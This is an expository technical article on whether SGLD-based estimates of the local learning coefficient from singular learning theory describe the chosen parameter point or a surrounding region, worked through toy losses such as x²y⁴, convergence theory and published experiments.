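# Whether SGLD-based estimators can resolve nearby points with different local learning coefficients

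## What a local learning coefficient is and how SGLD estimates it

The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate a model's loss is around one setting of its parameters, meaning how much room the parameters have to move while the loss stays almost as low. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Researchers use it to follow what happens inside a network during training. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, the estimated coefficient jumps at discrete moments as new internal structure forms.

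The local learning coefficient is known exactly for only a few families of models. For other models, people estimate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that starts at the chosen parameter and takes noisy gradient steps around it. The sampler has to move to produce an estimate, and nearby points can have different coefficients. An estimate made at one point might therefore reflect the lower coefficient of a more degenerate point nearby.

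### Volume near a minimum

Here w is the list of all d parameters, L(w) is the average loss over the data distribution, and L_n(w) is the average loss on a sample of n examples. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which for regression with Gaussian noise is the squared error up to constants. Let w* be a minimum of L. The set of minima consists of all parameters with the same lowest loss, and the difference K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) is zero on that set and positive elsewhere.

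Textbook statistics deals mostly with regular models, where different parameters always give different predictions and the loss rises quadratically in every direction from a single lowest point. Neural networks break these conditions, so they are called singular. Their minima can form a curve or a surface, which may cross itself, and the loss can rise more slowly than quadratically away from these minima.

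To define the coefficient, take a small ball around w* and a tolerance δ, and let V(δ) be the volume of the parameters in the ball with K(w) < δ. As δ goes to zero, the volume shrinks as

V(δ) ∝ δ^λ(w*) · (−log δ)^(m−1).

The exponent λ(w*) is the local learning coefficient. The whole number m, the multiplicity, adds a logarithmic correction when it is larger than one. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) gives the definition in this form. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) writes the same exponent as the limit of log(V(aδ)/V(δ)) / log a, for any fixed a between 0 and 1, which is easier to interpret. Cutting the tolerance to a sixteenth leaves a quarter of the volume if λ is 1/2, and half of it if λ is 1/4. A lower coefficient means that the volume of good parameters shrinks more slowly as the tolerance is reduced, and that the point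 is more degenerate.

With one parameter and K = w², the condition K < δ holds on an interval of length 2√δ, so λ = 1/2. With K = w⁴, the length is 2δ^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Multiplying K by a hundred narrows both intervals but does not change λ in either case. A loss that is quadratic in all d parameters has λ = d/2, which is the value at the minimum of every regular model.

### A loss whose coefficient jumps

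Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, introduced the SGLD estimator and tried it on small regressions whose coefficients anyone can work out by hand. One of them has two parameters and predicts the output w₁·w₂²·u from an input u. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the outputs are pure noise with variance 1/4, so the best possible prediction is zero. The expected excess loss is then (w₁w₂²)² divided by twice the noise variance, or 2w₁²w₂⁴. The factor 2 does not affect any exponent. Dropping it, and writing x for w₁ and y for w₂, leaves

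K(x,y) = x²y⁴.

This loss is zero exactly when x = 0 or y = 0, so the set of minima is the two coordinate axes.

In a small ball around a point (0,b) on the y-axis, with b ≠ 0, y⁴ is close to b⁴, so K is close to b⁴x². The condition K < δ then confines x to a strip of half-width √δ/b² and hardly restricts y. The strip's area is proportional to √δ, so λ(0,b) = 1/2. Around a point (a,0) on the x-axis, with a ≠ 0, K is close to a²y⁴. The strip there has half-width (δ/a²)^(1/4), so λ(a,0) = 1/4.

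Near the origin both factors can reach zero, so finding the area requires an integral. In the square |x|, |y| ≤ r, K < δ means |x| < √δ/y². When |y| < δ^(1/4)/√r, this bound exceeds r, so every x in the square qualifies. For larger |y|, the allowed range of x narrows as 1/y². Integrating over the square gives an area of 8√r·δ^(1/4) − 4√δ/r. The first term dominates for small δ, so λ(0,0) = 1/4, with multiplicity one.

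Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, states that for a product of powers, λ at the origin is the smallest reciprocal of the exponents, and the multiplicity m is the number of times that value occurs. For x²y⁴ the reciprocals are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. For x²y² both are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

On the y-axis, λ = 1/2 at (0,b) for every b > 0, however small, but λ = 1/4 at the origin. At any fixed tolerance δ, the area grows as b falls because the strip's half-width is √δ/b². This doesn't change λ, which is the exponent of δ and doesn't depend on the factor 1/b².

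The loss rises as a square across the y-axis and as a fourth power across the x-axis, so λ differs between the two. Counting flat directions would miss this difference, because each axis is a line of minima with one direction along it and one across it.

Minima of larger models can also have different local learning coefficients. In deep linear networks, which multiply weight matrices together with no activation function between them, the coefficient depends on the pattern of matrix ranks at the minimum. *From Global to Local* (2025) gives formulas for the coefficient at any minimum of such a network.

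### Why a more degenerate point is always some distance away

Points with low λ cannot lie arbitrarily close to a point with high λ, despite what the running example might suggest. The reason is easiest to see from an equivalent definition. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (Jaudon, 2026) uses the geometers' name for λ(w*), the real log canonical threshold, and defines it as the supremum of the powers s for which K^(−s) has a finite integral over some ball around w*. K^(−s) goes to infinity at the minima, so the integral diverges at a smaller s when more volume lies close to them.

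If the integral is finite over some ball around w*, it is also finite over any smaller ball inside it centered at another minimum P, so λ(P) is at least s. Near w* the coefficient can take only finitely many values, because each is a ratio from the finite list produced there by a change of coordinates called the resolution of singularities. If s is below λ(w*) but above the next lower value on the list, then every minimum P in the corresponding ball has λ(P) ≥ λ(w*).

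This property is called lower semicontinuity. The coefficient can drop suddenly at a special point, as it does at the origin in the example, but it cannot jump up. Less degenerate points may lie arbitrarily close to w*, but they don't change the coefficient there, because the volume exponent of a region is the lowest local coefficient among its points. Lin proves this for any compact region. Lau and colleagues define λ(w*) using a ball that contains no minimum more degenerate than w*, and a small enough ball always meets this condition.

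For the point (0,b), the nearest more degenerate minimum is the origin, at distance |b|. A ball around (0,b) has exponent 1/2 if its radius is below |b| and 1/4 if its radius is larger. The definition always allows a smaller ball, but a sampler's settings determine the scale it explores, so whether an estimator can separate the two points depends on that scale.

Semicontinuity holds for one fixed loss and can fail when the loss changes slightly. One of Jaudon's examples, squared so that it can serve as a loss, is (x² + y² + z² + cz)². With c = 0, its only minimum is the origin, where λ is 3/4. For any other c, however small, the minima form a sphere of diameter |c| through the origin, and λ is 1/2 at every point on the sphere. Since a sampler uses L_n and λ is defined using L, semicontinuity alone does not justify applying values from one to the other.

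### From a volume to an average loss

Nobody can measure V(δ) directly in a network with a million parameters, so the estimator uses the integral of exp(−nK(w)) over a small ball around w* to estimate the exponent λ. The integrand is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above it, so the integral is roughly the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) when m = 1. The negative logarithm of the integral is then λ log n plus a constant.

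Watanabe's theory makes this precise for the loss on actual data. The local free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the integral of exp(−nL_n(w)), weighted by a prior density, over the ball. For large n,

F_n = n·L_n(w*) + λ(w*)·log n − (m−1)·log log n + a bounded random remainder.

Here λ is the coefficient of log n in the penalty for singling out the region around w*. The formula is hard to evaluate because the integral is intractable in high dimension and a gradient-based sampler cannot use the ball's hard boundary.

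Lau and colleagues deal with the edge by replacing the ball with a Gaussian prior centred at w*. The sampler then targets the localized distribution, whose density is proportional to

exp( −nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² ).

The localization strength γ sets how quickly the Gaussian weight falls off with distance from the chain's centre, and the inverse temperature β sets how heavily the loss counts. Unlike a ball, which excludes all points outside it, the Gaussian gives every point positive weight. For a chain centred at (0,b), it multiplies the weight of the origin by exp(−γb²/2), which is small when γb² is large.

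We can find λ from an average instead of computing the integral. Let t = nβ, and let Z(t) be the integral of exp(−tK) over the region. By the volume argument, Z(t) is proportional to t^(−λ), so −log Z(t) equals λ log t plus a constant. Differentiating both sides with respect to t shows that the average of K under the density proportional to exp(−tK) is λ/t. Multiplying this average excess loss by t therefore gives λ, with a correction of −(m−1)/log t when the multiplicity m exceeds one.

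Near (0,b), where K is close to b⁴x², the density exp(−tb⁴x²) makes x Gaussian with variance 1/(2tb⁴). The average of tK is then tb⁴/(2tb⁴) = 1/2, since b and t cancel. Near (a,0), K has a fourth power instead of a square, and the same kind of calculation gives 1/4. A sampler that stayed in one of these neighbourhoods would therefore return the right coefficient however steep the loss was.

For data rather than the idealised K, Lau and colleagues take β = 1/log n. Watanabe had shown that at this temperature the average of nL_n agrees with the free energy in its two leading terms. Subtracting the loss at w* leaves the estimator

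λ̂(w*) = nβ · [ average of L_n(w) over the localized distribution − L_n(w*) ].

With n = 1000, setting β = 1/log n makes β about 0.145 and t about 145. At a point with λ = 1/2, the samples would have an average excess loss of roughly 0.0034. Chen and Murfet report that later work often departs from 1/log n because SGLD behaves better at other temperatures, and note that Watanabe's theorem also covers a constant multiple of 1/log n.

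### The sampler and its four settings

SGLD supplies the samples. The chain starts at w*, and at each step it draws a minibatch B of the data, computes the gradient of the loss on it, and changes the parameters by

Δw = (ε/2) · [ −nβ·∇L_B(w) + γ·(w* − w) ] + Gaussian noise of variance ε in each coordinate.

The gradient term pushes the chain toward lower loss, the γ term pulls it back toward w* like a spring, and the noise keeps it from settling. After T steps, the estimate is nβ times the difference between the average recorded loss and the loss at w*. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025), published at the AISTATS conference in May 2025, presents the method and applies it to deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, image models and transformer language models.

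In the running example, the first SGLD step from the point (0,b) is entirely noise. The gradient of x²y⁴ is (2xy⁴, 4x²y³), which vanishes when x = 0, and the spring exerts no force because the chain starts at its centre. Once noise moves x away from zero, the loss pushes it back with a force proportional to b⁴. The loss barely resists movement in y, because the force in that direction contains x², which stays tiny. So x is a stiff direction and y is a flat one, and the flat direction leads straight to the origin.

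The localization strength γ determines how far the chain can move along a flat direction in the long run. Where the loss is completely flat, the chain converges to a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√γ in each coordinate. If γ is too large, the localization term overwhelms the loss gradient and the samples no longer reflect the shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10 for problematic chains.

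The inverse temperature β matters only through the product t = nβ, except that n may also affect the sampled loss itself. The chain samples points whose loss is about λ/t above the minimum. Raising t confines it to lower loss and so to narrower strips around the set of minima. Chen and Murfet compare the inverse temperature to a dial that sets the estimator's resolution of the loss landscape.

The step size ε is the variance of the noise at each step, and it also scales the gradient and the pull toward the starting point. Lau and colleagues found it to be the most important setting in practice. If the step size is too small, the chain may not reach equilibrium in the time available, which makes the estimate too low. A step size that is too large causes numerical errors that inflate the estimate or make the chain diverge.

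The chain length T determines how much of the localized distribution the chain can visit. While the spring's pull is still negligible, the chain typically drifts a distance of √(εT), its reach, along a flat coordinate. A chain that stops early has sampled a smaller region than γ alone would allow. Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the recorded loss stops rising and discarding everything before that point.

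Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) point out in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* that SGLD estimates come without a proof that a given chain has converged. Their algorithm computes λ exactly for polynomial losses in two parameters, partly so that samplers can be checked against exact values.

In their test of x²y⁴, Lau and colleagues centred the chain at the origin, where no neighbouring point is more degenerate and could distort the estimate. They used γ = 1, ε = 0.0005 and T = 10,000. If the same chain were centred at (0,1), the Gaussian would allow it a standard deviation of 1 along the y-axis, and its reach would be √5, or about 2.2. Both are large enough for the chain to get to the origin, which is at distance 1. The average would then weight losses recorded near the origin and near (0,1) equally.

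*Math for AI safety* describes the target of estimation as the coefficient computed in a neighbourhood of the solution that training reached. The definition allows this neighbourhood to be arbitrarily small, but in the estimator γ, β, ε and T jointly determine its size. The open question is therefore which points determine λ̂(w*).

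## The case that the estimate describes the chosen point

If λ̂(w*) describes w* itself, chains started at two points with different coefficients should give estimates in the right order, even when both points belong to the same set of minima. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) report that Lau, Murfet and Wei claimed their estimator can order critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, by how degenerate they are. Chen and colleagues add that the correct values can be hard to obtain. Lau, Murfet and Wei also check their estimates against exact values known from theory for deep linear networks. For models without known coefficients, they compare estimates made under the same conditions.

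Order is easier to recover than exact values because errors that affect both points alike do not change it. Suppose a sampler that stops too early returns 70% of the true value everywhere. Coefficients of 1/2 and 1/4 then come out as 0.35 and 0.175, which are still in the right order. This only works if the sampler has the same settings at both points. When Lau and colleagues compared training runs of ResNet18, an image classifier whose true coefficients are unknown, they chose the sampler settings in a calibration run and kept them fixed for each set of experiments. The estimates fell as they raised the learning rate or momentum used in training, or reduced the batch size. *From Global to Local* measures how well estimates recover order with an order preservation rate, the share of all pairs of estimates that are in the same order as their true values.

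The theory behind the estimator does not prove that the estimate describes w*. Lau and colleagues show that the average loss recovers the coefficient of log n in a free energy computed with the Gaussian prior in place of the ball. They conjecture that this coefficient equals λ(w*) under certain conditions on γ but leave the conditions and the proof to later work, so the case that the estimate describes w* rests on experiments.

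In one experiment, Lau and colleagues trained a network of 1.9 million parameters to classify handwritten digits, 80 times with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 80 times with entropy-SGD, a variant designed to find parameters with low local free energy. They expected entropy-SGD to find more degenerate minima, and the estimates for its minima were lower. However, nobody knows the true coefficients of these minima, and the free energy depends on a region around each one, so the result would look the same if the estimates described those regions.

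### Two regions of one loss

A more direct test would start two chains on one set of minima, at points with known, different coefficients. To see what it requires, take a loss with two parameters and

K = (w₁ − 1)² · (w₁² + w₂²)⁴.

K is zero on the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. Near a point (1,b) on the line, the second factor is close to the positive constant (1 + b²)⁴, so K grows as the square of the distance from the line and λ = 1/2. Near the origin, the first factor is close to 1, so K is close to r⁸, where r is the distance from the origin. The region where K < δ is then roughly a disc of radius δ^(1/8), whose area is proportional to δ^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

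This point is an isolated minimum, unlike the origin in the running example, and a chain that starts on the line has to pass through points of higher loss to reach it.

Suppose one chain starts at (1.0, 0.3), on the line, and another at (0, 0). If the estimates describe the chosen points, the first should be about 1/2 and the second about 1/4.

Only the chain started at (1.0, 0.3) can test whether a more degenerate minimum nearby lowers the estimate, because it has one 1.04 away, at the origin. If the chain spent long periods there, the losses it recorded would pull its estimate toward 1/4. The chain started at the origin has no more degenerate neighbour, so its estimate should be 1/4 whether it describes the point or the region around it. An estimate near 1/2 from (1.0, 0.3) might only mean that the chain stopped before it could reach the origin. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 5000, for example,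 its reach is about 0.7.

The two regions are fairly close together at the usual temperature. With n = 1000 and β = 1/log n, t is about 145, and a chain at the origin has an average excess loss of about 0.25/145. Since K is close to r⁸, the chain typically samples points about 0.45 from the origin, almost halfway to the line. The constant in front of K has little effect on this distance, which depends only on the constant's eighth root.

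Lau and colleagues tested deep linear networks by starting chains at randomly chosen minima, but they compared each estimate with the lowest coefficient on the whole set of minima. Close agreement in these tests therefore cannot show that an estimate describes the point where its chain started.

A separate comparison suggests that minibatch noise, another possible source of error, has little effect on the estimate. Lau and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient of a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons, using both SGLD on minibatches of 32 and a full-gradient sampler that corrects its numerical errors by rejecting some steps. The two estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. But both samplers target the same localized distribution, so their agreement doesn't show which points determine the estimate.

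### What a correct average leaves open

Even when the estimates are in the correct order on average, many single runs can get the order wrong. How many do depends on the scatter of the estimates. The first derivative of log Z(t) gave the mean of K as λ/t, and the second derivative gives its variance as λ/t². So tK, whose average is the estimate, has mean λ and variance λ.

A single sample of tK has a standard deviation of 0.71 when λ = 1/2 and 0.5 when λ = 1/4, both larger than the gap of 0.25 between the two coefficients. A chain averages many samples, but consecutive samples lie close together, so thousands of steps may be equivalent to far fewer independent draws. If each chain is equivalent to N independent draws, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of √(0.75/N), which is 0.27 for N = 10 and 0.09 for N = 100. If we treat the errors as Gaussian, about 18%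 of pairs would be in the wrong order for N = 10 and about 0.2% for N = 100.

Averaging over 100 repeats would divide the scatter by ten. Even with N = 10, the difference between the two means would then have an error of only about 0.03, so the means would almost certainly be in the right order, although nearly one in five individual pairs of runs would be reversed. Correctly ordered means therefore show only that the estimator has no bias large enough to reverse the order. The overlap between the two distributions matters more for a single pair of runs.

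The data add a further error that a longer chain cannot remove. The estimator subtracts the sample loss at w*, but the minimum of the sample loss lies slightly elsewhere. For one parameter and a quadratic loss, the sample loss at w* exceeds its minimum by 1/(2n) on average. The estimator multiplies this excess by nβ, which lowers the estimate by β/2 on average, with a standard deviation of β/√2 between datasets. With n = 1000 and β = 1/log n, these values are about 0.07 and 0.10. Both shrink as 1/log n, so increasing n from a thousand to a million only halves them.

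Lau and colleagues used only four chains of 400 steps for each digit classifier, and 20 chains of 200 draws for a small transformer language model. With samples this small, a comparison of two points needs to consider how much the estimates vary between chains as well as their means. That variation doesn't include error from the data, because all the chains use the same dataset.

### Errors that differ between points

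The estimates also preserve the order of the two coefficients only if the errors at the two points are similar, which even a perfect sampler does not guarantee. The coefficient is defined in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, and at a finite temperature the average of tK can fall short of it by different amounts at the two points.

For K = x²y⁴ with n = 1000, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, integrating over the localized distribution gives an average tK of about 0.21 at the origin, where λ = 0.25.

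Multiplicity can cause a larger error. For K = x²y², where λ is 0.50 with multiplicity two, the exact average of tK at the same settings is about 0.36. Much of the difference comes from the logarithm in the volume formula, whose effect on the average shrinks only as 1/log t.

An error of this size can hide a difference between two points. The loss x⁴ + y⁸ has λ = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 and multiplicity one. At the same n and γ, its exact average is also about 0.36. Even a perfect sampler would therefore give about the same estimate at two points whose coefficients are 1/2 and 3/8. The claim that the estimates rank points correctly is safest when the coefficients are far apart or the multiplicities are equal.

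The finite temperature, the data and a chain that has not run long enough can each produce a low estimate, so a low estimate does not prove that a nearby point's lower coefficient has affected it.

### Equal coefficients and a model with known values

If an estimate describes the chosen point, it should also be the same at points with equal local learning coefficients. This is simple to check in ReLU networks, because dividing one layer's weights and biases by a positive number α and multiplying the next layer's weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged. Rescaling a minimum this way gives another point in the same set of minima, with the same local learning coefficient, for any α. Lau and colleagues varied α over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed constant up to statistical error.

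This result required a modified sampler with a separate scale for each layer, set by hand from the known α. Ordinary SGLD would have required impractically small steps. The result supports the estimator when the user knows how the parameters have been stretched, but a user comparing two arbitrary points of a trained network usually doesn't.

Chen and colleagues tested the order of estimates on a small network with known coefficients. Their model compresses six features into two hidden dimensions and reconstructs them. Each feature corresponds to a vector in the plane, and at several critical points these vectors form regular polygons. In a pentagon, five features have vectors of equal length and the sixth has none. A variant, the 5⁺-gon, has the same five vectors but a positive bias for the unused feature. In a hexagon, all six features have vectors.

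The model has 18 parameters. The loss changes quadratically in 14 directions at the pentagon and in 17 at each of the other two critical points, and λ at each point is half that number. Chen and colleagues used n = 5000, γ = 0.1, ε = 0.00005 and T = 10,000, with ten chains for each point.

| Critical point | True coefficient | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
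| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 |

The pentagon correctly has the lowest estimate. If the scatter is Gaussian, though, a single chain at the pentagon would give a higher estimate than a single chain at the hexagon about one time in ten. The 5⁺-gon and the hexagon have equal coefficients, yet their estimates differ by 0.9, more than half the true gap of 1.5 between the pentagon and the hexagon. Someone who did not know the true values might conclude that the 5⁺-gon and the hexagon differ in degeneracy.

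Three variants of the square have similar losses, and the scatter between chains is larger there relative to the gaps between the mean estimates. Nobody has derived the variants' coefficients for six features. The mean estimates are 1.0, 1.6 and 1.9, with standard deviations between chains of 0.7 to 0.9, so estimates from single chains would often fall in a different order from the means.

The pentagon, the 5⁺-gon and the hexagon have different losses, so they do not belong to one set of minima. Chen and colleagues used these differences to select their chains, because some chains left the starting polygon and fell to another critical point with lower loss, which can make an estimate negative. They discarded every chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point, and chose the step size by hand so that most chains passed.

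On a set of minima, this check would miss chains that drift to a more degenerate point. All points in the set have the same minimum loss, so when a chain drifts from (0,b) to the origin in the running example, its loss never falls below the starting value, apart from small fluctuations in the data. Its average loss falls only because samples near the origin have a smaller excess loss, which would also happen if the chosen point were itself more degenerate.

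## The case that the estimate describes a region around the point

On the other reading, λ̂(w*) describes the region the chain samples, and w* matters only because it determines where that region lies. Two chains that cover the same region should then give the same estimate, even if they start at points with different coefficients. The estimator's theory supports this reading, because its theorems are about neighbourhoods, and the sampler does not enforce the neighbourhoods they assume.

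### A theorem about neighbourhoods

The free energy of a small ball around w* contains the term λ(w*) log n. To prove this, Lau and colleagues assume that w* is at least as degenerate as every other point in the ball with the same loss, meaning that λ(w*) ≤ λ(P) for every P in the ball with L(P) = L(w*).

In the running example, a ball around (0,b) that contains the origin violates this condition. Ignoring constants, the part near (0,b) contributes n^(−1/2) to the integral of exp(−nK), and the part near the origin contributes n^(−1/4). With n = 1,000,000 these are 0.001 and 0.032, so almost all of the integral comes from the part near the origin, and the free energy grows as (1/4) log n.

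The original theorem, in Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), applies to a whole set of parameters and takes the minimum over every coordinate patch that the resolution of singularities produces. Lau and colleagues get a local version by using the ball as the set of parameters. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to reinforcement learning, replacing the loss with the regret, which is the shortfall in expected reward. It writes the coefficient as λ(U) for a neighbourhood U and recovers λ(w*) as the limit over balls of shrinking radius, but a sampler with fixed settings never takes that limit.

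The loss doesn't keep the samples near w* either. Watanabe proves that when β is proportional to 1/log n, parameters whose loss is clearly above the minimum contribute a vanishing share of the average. The samples therefore concentrate around the set of minima, but the result doesn't determine where on that set. In the running example, they concentrate around the two axes and can lie anywhere along them, so only the edge of the ball keeps them close to (0,b).

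### Replacing the ball with a Gaussian

Watanabe's theorem requires a compact (closed and bounded) set of parameters. *From Global to Local*, by Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland, includes this requirement and the condition on degeneracy in its definition of the estimator. Its experiments instead use a Gaussian, which has unbounded support, and Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that this departs from the theory. Elliott and colleagues make the same substitution.

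The theory treats the Gaussian as a prior. A prior that is positive everywhere changes the free energy only by an amount that stays bounded as n grows, so it has little influence when n is large. A Gaussian of fixed width reduces the weight of distant minima only by a factor that does not depend on n.

The difference already matters at moderate n. Take a chain centred at (0,1) in the running example, with γ = 1 and, as before, n = 1000 and t about 145. Integrating the localized distribution over x leaves the density of y:

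p(y) ∝ exp(−(y−1)²/2) / √(1 + 2ty⁴).

The numerator is 1.6 times larger at y = 1, where the chain starts, than at y = 0. The denominator is 17 times smaller at y = 0 than at y = 1, because the strip of low loss is much wider there. The density is therefore about ten times higher at y = 0 than at y = 1, and about 80% of the samples have y between −0.5 and 0.5.

The average of tK under this distribution is 0.23, compared with 0.21 for a chain centred at the origin. Even a perfect sampler would therefore give almost the same estimate at a point with λ = 1/2 as at a point with λ = 1/4.

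Lau and colleagues write λ̃(w*) for the coefficient that the Gaussian produces, to distinguish it from λ(w*). Watanabe's proof extends directly to λ̃(w*), but they warn that the average loss does not necessarily recover the free energy of the ball. It does so only if the two coefficients are equal, which they conjecture is true for suitable values of γ.

A Gaussian of fixed width gives every minimum positive weight, so the conjecture can hold at a point with more degenerate neighbours only if γ grows with n. Lau and colleagues say that all their experiments so far support the conjecture. But for deep linear networks, they compare their estimates with the lowest coefficient on the set of minima, and an estimate of a large region would also return that value.

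*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) treats the width of the Gaussian as part of what the sampler measures. In one example, the loss is linear with gradient g, and the estimate is −t²‖g‖²/γ. With t = 145 and a gradient of length 0.01, this is −2.1 for γ = 1 and −0.021 for γ = 100. The gradient is zero at a true minimum, so the example applies to networks that are still training.

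Cai also lists three conditions that the result requires to count as a local coefficient: the chain must run long enough to represent its target distribution, the starting point must be stationary, and the distribution must stay concentrated in the intended region as the temperature falls. A Gaussian of fixed width does not ensure this concentration when a more degenerate minimum lies nearby.

Comparisons may still hold when the width changes. Cai used a related estimator, based on the variance of the loss, to track five small image classifiers through training at four widths. The estimate fell early and rose later in 19 of the 20 combinations of classifier and width.

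The two readings can also explain the same measurement differently. Elliott and colleagues trained agents to find a goal in a grid. Once an agent had learned a near-optimal policy, its behaviour hardly changed, but the estimated coefficient gradually fell in every run. They conclude that training was moving toward simpler representations of the same policy. If the estimate describes a region, the parameters could instead have moved between equally degenerate points while getting closer to a more degenerate one. The chain would then have sampled more of that point's surroundings, which would also have lowered the estimate.

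### No guarantee of what the chain samples

The argument so far assumes that the chain samples the localized distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that no existing theorem guarantees this for deep linear networks, and that the same is probably true of neural networks in general. The proofs that SGLD converges to its target from anywhere in parameter space require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance. Many assume a global Lipschitz condition, under which the gradients at two points differ by at most a constant times the distance between the points. Others bound the squared gradient by a function with bounded second derivatives, which grows at most quadratically, so the gradient again grows at most linearly.

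Deep linear networks violate both conditions. In a network with N layers, each entry of the product of the weight matrices is a sum of products of N weights. Squaring the error doubles the degree, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that, with probability one, the highest-degree terms do not cancel. The loss is therefore a polynomial of degree 2N, and its gradient has degree 2N − 1. The gradient is linear only for N = 1, when the network has no degenerate minima. The running example, x²y⁴, also violates the conditions. It has degree six, so doubling the distance from the origin multiplies the gradient by 32.

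SGLD moves in finite steps, so a steep gradient can make it overshoot. *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method* (Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden, 2009) studies a random process pulled toward zero by a force equal to the cube of its position. Euler's method, like SGLD, advances the process in discrete steps. With a step of 0.01 and no noise, a chain at 20 jumps to −60 and then to 2100, while a chain within about 14 of zero moves inward.

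Hutzenthaler and colleagues prove that the average size of a value simulated over a fixed time goes to infinity even as the steps shrink. Extremely rare paths cause this, because their values grow faster than their probabilities fall. The paper also cites an earlier proof that the chain has a positive probability of diverging at any fixed step size.

This doesn't imply that every chain diverges, because over a fixed time a typical path still converges to the correct one as the steps shrink. But an average over paths that stay finite can also be wrong. In one of the simulations by Hutzenthaler and colleagues, where the noise grows with the position, the true average was 1.54. Of ten runs with 100,000 paths each, five ended in numerical failure and the other five gave values between 0.51 and 0.55.

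*Convergence of the stochastic Euler scheme for locally Lipschitz coefficients* (2009) gives a partial remedy by showing that averages over a growing number of simulated paths still converge, with probability one, if the force satisfies a one-sided Lipschitz condition. For a sampler, this means that the loss's downward curvature must be bounded. The running example does not satisfy even this condition, because at the point (r,r) the loss x²y⁴ has curvature of about −2.4r⁴ in one direction, which grows without limit in magnitude as r increases.

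Local convergence results avoid some of these difficulties. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) proves convergence to minima within a ball, provided that the squared gradient is at least a constant multiple of the excess loss. For x²y⁴, the ratio of the squared gradient to the excess loss is 4y⁴ + 16x²y². This ratio stays above a positive constant near (0,b) but falls to zero at the origin and along the x-axis, so the condition fails exactly at the more degenerate points. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) proves that noisy training of deep networks converges without first showing that the parameters settle into a sampler's target distribution. Neither result determines how a chain spreads along a set of minima.

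SGLD nevertheless gives useful estimates in deep linear networks with known coefficients. This may be because the chain stays in a bounded region where the gradient is moderate. Hitchcock and Hoogland think that convergence proofs for compact parameter spaces may be possible, but that these would not explain their own results, because their experiments impose no boundary. They call the region that a chain covers in practice its "effective support", and consider the question of what determines it a central open problem.

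An estimate averages over the points that the chain visits, so in that sense it always describes a region. But the claim predicts little until someone specifies the region, because a small enough region around w* gives the same answer as w* itself.

### Where the two readings disagree

The readings give different predictions only when the chain spends enough time near a more degenerate minimum to change the average. A stronger pull toward w* (a larger γ) can prevent this if it outweighs the extra volume of low loss near that minimum, but γ = 1 is too weak for the chain centred at (0,1).

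Keeping the chain near the point does not ensure an accurate estimate if the temperature is too high for the samples to reflect the local shape of the loss. At (0,0.2), with t = 145 and γ = 1, the Gaussian restricts x more than the loss does. If y were fixed at 0.2, so that the origin contributed nothing, the average of tK would still be 0.16 instead of 1/2. A larger γ would lower it further.

A chain may also stop before it reaches the neighbour. A fairly short chain started at (0,1) could return about 1/2 because it had hardly moved along the y-axis, while a much longer one with the same γ and β would approach 0.23. If an estimate settles and then falls as the chain gets longer, the early value described only the part of the region that the chain had covered by then.

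Tests with known values can distinguish between the readings if they include minima of the same loss with different coefficients. If the chains sampled more degenerate points nearby, the estimates would be too low at the less degenerate minima and about right at the most degenerate ones. *From Global to Local* reports the opposite pattern for SGLD in deep linear networks, with estimates that are accurate at randomly drawn minima and too low at the most degenerate ones.

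## How strong the localization must be

The γ needed to keep a more degenerate minimum from dominating the average depends on how far away that minimum is and how much lower its coefficient is. The calculations below do not come from a published source unless one is named. They assume a perfect sampler, so a longer chain or a smaller step size would not remove the errors described.

### How two minima compete for weight

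Take a chain centred at w*, with coefficient λ, and another point P of the same set of minima, at distance r and with a lower coefficient λ′. By the volume argument, the neighbourhood of w* contributes about C·t^(−λ) to the integral of the localized density, where C does not depend on t. The neighbourhood of P contributes about C′·t^(−λ′)·exp(−γr²/2), because the Gaussian multiplies all weights near P by roughly the same factor. The weight of P relative to w* is therefore

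R = (C′/C) · t^(λ−λ′) · exp(−γr²/2).

The power of t favours P and the exponential favours w*. If we ignore the constants, the two sides balance at

γ = 2(λ − λ′)·log t / r².

Nearly all the samples come from around P when γ is well below this value, and from around w* when γ is well above it. The change is fairly sharp, since raising γ by 2/r² divides R by about 2.7.

The same two contributions determine the estimate. The average excess loss is minus the derivative of log Z(t), and applying this to the sum of the two contributions gives

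λ̂ ≈ (λ + R·λ′) / (1 + R),

which is the mean of the two coefficients, weighted by how much of the distribution lies near each point. An estimate can therefore fall between the two coefficients and match neither, even if the sampler works perfectly.

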